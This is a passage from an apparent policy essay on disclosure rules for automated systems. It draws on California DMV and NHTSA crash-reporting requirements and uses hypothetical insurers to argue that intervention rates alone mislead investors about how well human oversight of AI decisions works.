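The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped disengagement reports in its 2026 rules. The old requirement counted precautionary and routine takeovers, which often had nothing to do with a failure. Companies had made this argument themselves, and they had an interest in reporting less, but the DMV also added several new figures:

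- During tests with a driver, companies report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably.
- During driverless tests, they report cases in which a car becomes immobilized.
- They report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car must slow by at least 3 meters per second, braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.
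- They report the miles they drive in automated mode each month.

Standard templates define each item, so the figures should be easier to compare. A company no longer looks worse when a driver takes over as a precaution, so it has much less reason to discourage drivers from doing so.

The new figures still depend partly on companies' judgment. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver takes over, a company might say that nothing malfunctioned and not report the takeover. Hard braking is harder to dispute because the car's sensors record it. However, a company could program its cars to brake just below the reporting threshold even when braking harder would be safer.

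### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving fully automated driving or the more advanced driver-assistance systems. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave it out because the system switched off just before impact.

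NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to a hospital, an air bag goes off, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. For fully automated cars, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these cars monthly and can leave out many that cause $1,000 of damage or less. The amendment also ended most duplicate crash reports.

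In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep these requirements. It declined commenters' requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It described the order as an early warning system for defects that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

These reports can lead to changes without investors' help. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving car developer, after identifying 16 crashes, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to fix software that could make them change lanes without yielding. All 16 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, so a count of cars with monitors would have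 been falsely reassuring. Avride said its incidents per mile had fallen, but the federal crash reports do not include the mileage needed to check this.

Complying with the order also takes fairly little time. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on it, or about 175 hours each. An AI incident rule could take more time, because a crash is usually easier to recognize than a wrong decision.

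### Counting harms and counting interventions

A company with fewer crashes than another is probably safer if both drive the same distance in similar conditions and report honestly. The same is not true of human interventions. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision:

- intervention rate = system's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch
- rate of errors that reach customers = system's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

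Publishing only the intervention rate could weaken oversight, because investors cannot use it alone to calculate either the system's error rate or the share of errors that reviewers catch. The claims made by Presto and allegedly by Nate's founder suggest that investors already want a low intervention rate, and the easiest way to lower it is to have reviewers check less carefully.

But a disclosure rule cannot rely only on reports of harm, since some harms never come to light and serious accidents are rare. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate differences in severe crash rates. Investors therefore also need figures on oversight and a way to tell whether the oversight works.

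### Two insurers with the same intervention rate

Alder and Birch are hypothetical insurers that each use an AI system to decide one million claims a year. Both companies require a person to approve every decision, and reviewers at each change 2% of them. But Alder's system gets 2.5% of claims wrong and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, while Birch's system gets 10% wrong and its reviewers catch only 20%. Reviewers at each company therefore correct 20,000 decisions, but 5,000 errors reach Alder's customers and 80,000 reach Birch's.

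| Possible disclosure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 2% | 2% |
| Decisions taken without review | 0% | 0% |
| Share of outputs checked again later | 1% | 1% |
| Decisions per reviewer each year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions found by an independent recheck | 0.5% | 8% |
| Who can stop the system | Any reviewer | One senior executive |
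| Serious incidents reported | 1 | 0 |

The first three figures are the same for both companies. An investor who saw only those figures might prefer Birch, because it employs 10 reviewers instead of 100 and saves $9 million a year if each reviewer costs $100,000.

The number of decisions per reviewer is the first sign of trouble. If each reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on claims, Alder's have almost ten minutes for each decision and Birch's have less than one. The planted errors show that Birch's reviewers miss more. The time per decision would not prove this by itself, since Birch's claims might be simpler.

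The independent recheck comes closest to measuring harm. Suppose outside experts examine 2,000 randomly chosen decisions at each company after the reviewers have approved them. They would expect to find about ten errors at Alder and 160 at Birch. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points for Alder and 1.2 for Birch, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference. At half an hour per decision, each recheck would take 1,000 hours, less than one reviewer's working year.

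Counting serious incidents can make the company with better oversight look less safe. Suppose a faulty update made both Alder's and Birch's systems undervalue hail damage. If Alder's reviewers noticed the pattern and the company reported it, but nobody at Birch did, Alder would show one more incident than Birch even though both systems had the same fault.

A third insurer, Cedar, has no reviewers, but its AI system errs on 0.4% of claims. Cedar would report that 100% of its decisions take effect without review, yet 4,000 errors reach its customers, fewer than at Alder. A high automation level is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness, and a rule that required insurers to publish only their automation level could push Cedar to hire reviewers it does not need.

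Cedar still needs someone who can stop the system. If an update made half of its decisions wrong, customers would receive about 1,370 wrong decisions a day until someone stopped the system. A company could hold unannounced drills and publish how long it took to stop the system. Investors would learn more from those times than from the job title of the person authorized to stop it.

### How companies could game the figures

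Managers can improve each of these figures without improving oversight, but a careful rule could make this harder.

| Figure | How a company could flatter it | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions taken without review | Count a quick click as a review | Typical review time as well |
| Decisions per reviewer | Count managers who rarely review anything | Hours spent reviewing, including contractors' hours |
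| Share of outputs checked | Check the easiest cases | A random sample |
| Planted errors caught | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers | An outside auditor who designs and plants them |
| Wrong decisions found by a recheck | Define "wrong" narrowly | A fixed definition for each type of decision |
| Time to stop the system | Announce the drill beforehand | Unannounced drills |
| Serious incidents | Avoid looking for them | Regular independent rechecks |

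A company could also lower its reported error rate by counting trivial decisions. If Birch's AI system also sent three million simple confirmations without a mistake, Birch could report 80,000 errors in four million outputs, or 2% instead of 8%. The mining rule guards against a similar trick by requiring separate figures for each mine. An AI rule could require separate figures for each important type of decision, such as refusing a claim or setting a price.

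Lin and colleagues recommend deciding what a figure should show before choosing the data. For insurers, the question might be how often an AI system and its reviewers together wrongly refuse a valid claim. A rule would then have to specify what counts as a wrongful refusal, which claims are covered and who decides whether a refusal was wrong. Experts will sometimes disagree, so the recheck should also report how often.

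Even with good figures, investors may not be able to rank companies, because an insurer that covers complicated business losses will probably make more errors than one that covers broken phone screens. Following one company over time may be more useful. If its recheck error rate doubles in the year after it dismisses half its reviewers, and its mix of claims has not changed, investors have good reason to ask why.

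### Trade secrets

A competitor could not copy a system from its yearly error rate, which reveals nothing about how the system works. Companies may still object that disclosing safety and automation figures would help competitors. Nate's founder allegedly called the company's automation rate a trade secret. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items in a crash report: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions its developer designed it for, and the written description of the crash. It may reject even these claims.

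Some details should stay confidential. If an insurer disclosed that people review only claims above $10,000, criminals could submit false claims for $9,900. The insurer could instead publish the share of claims that people review, by number and by value, and disclose the threshold only to its auditor and regulator.

### Auditing

NHTSA rejected independent verification partly because it would delay urgent reports and add to companies' costs. Delay matters much less for a yearly figure than for a crash report due within five days. The allegations against Nate's founder suggest that a figure nobody checks may be of little use.

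A company usually has the best data on its own system and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues give the example of a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles in Waymo cars with crashes by human drivers. Waymo's mileage records made the comparison possible, but its involvement makes independent replication important. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods, outside audits and controlled access to data. For Alder and Birch, an auditor could draw the random sample directly from each company's records and choose the experts who recheck it.

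An audit of ordinary decisions cannot rule out a rare disaster. If the experts find no catastrophic errors among 2,000 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 errors a year at a company that decides a million claims a year. If a system could cause a disaster, investors would also need to know about near misses and how quickly people can stop the system.

### Liability

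If Birch has to publish that 8% of its decisions are wrong, customers' lawyers will use the figure in court. Companies may oppose the rule for this reason, but people who think companies should pay for the harm they cause will see it as a benefit. The rule would have to require companies to measure their error rates as well as disclose them, or a company could avoid learning its rate, much as DuPont put off its study.

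Mistaken accusations could also hurt companies. An article on Mondaq criticizes the requirement that mining companies disclose citations even if MSHA later reduces or withdraws them. An AI rule could reduce this unfairness by letting companies report the outcome of each disputed incident beside the original entry. It could also protect a company from lawsuits over an honest mistake in estimating its error rate, while still letting customers sue over the errors themselves.

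Protecting honest reports will achieve little if hiding the figures costs a company less than publishing them. Under the federal crash-reporting order, the penalty is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Birch saves $9 million a year by employing fewer reviewers than Alder. A single violation would have to continue for almost 11 months at that daily rate for the penalty to equal a year's savings.
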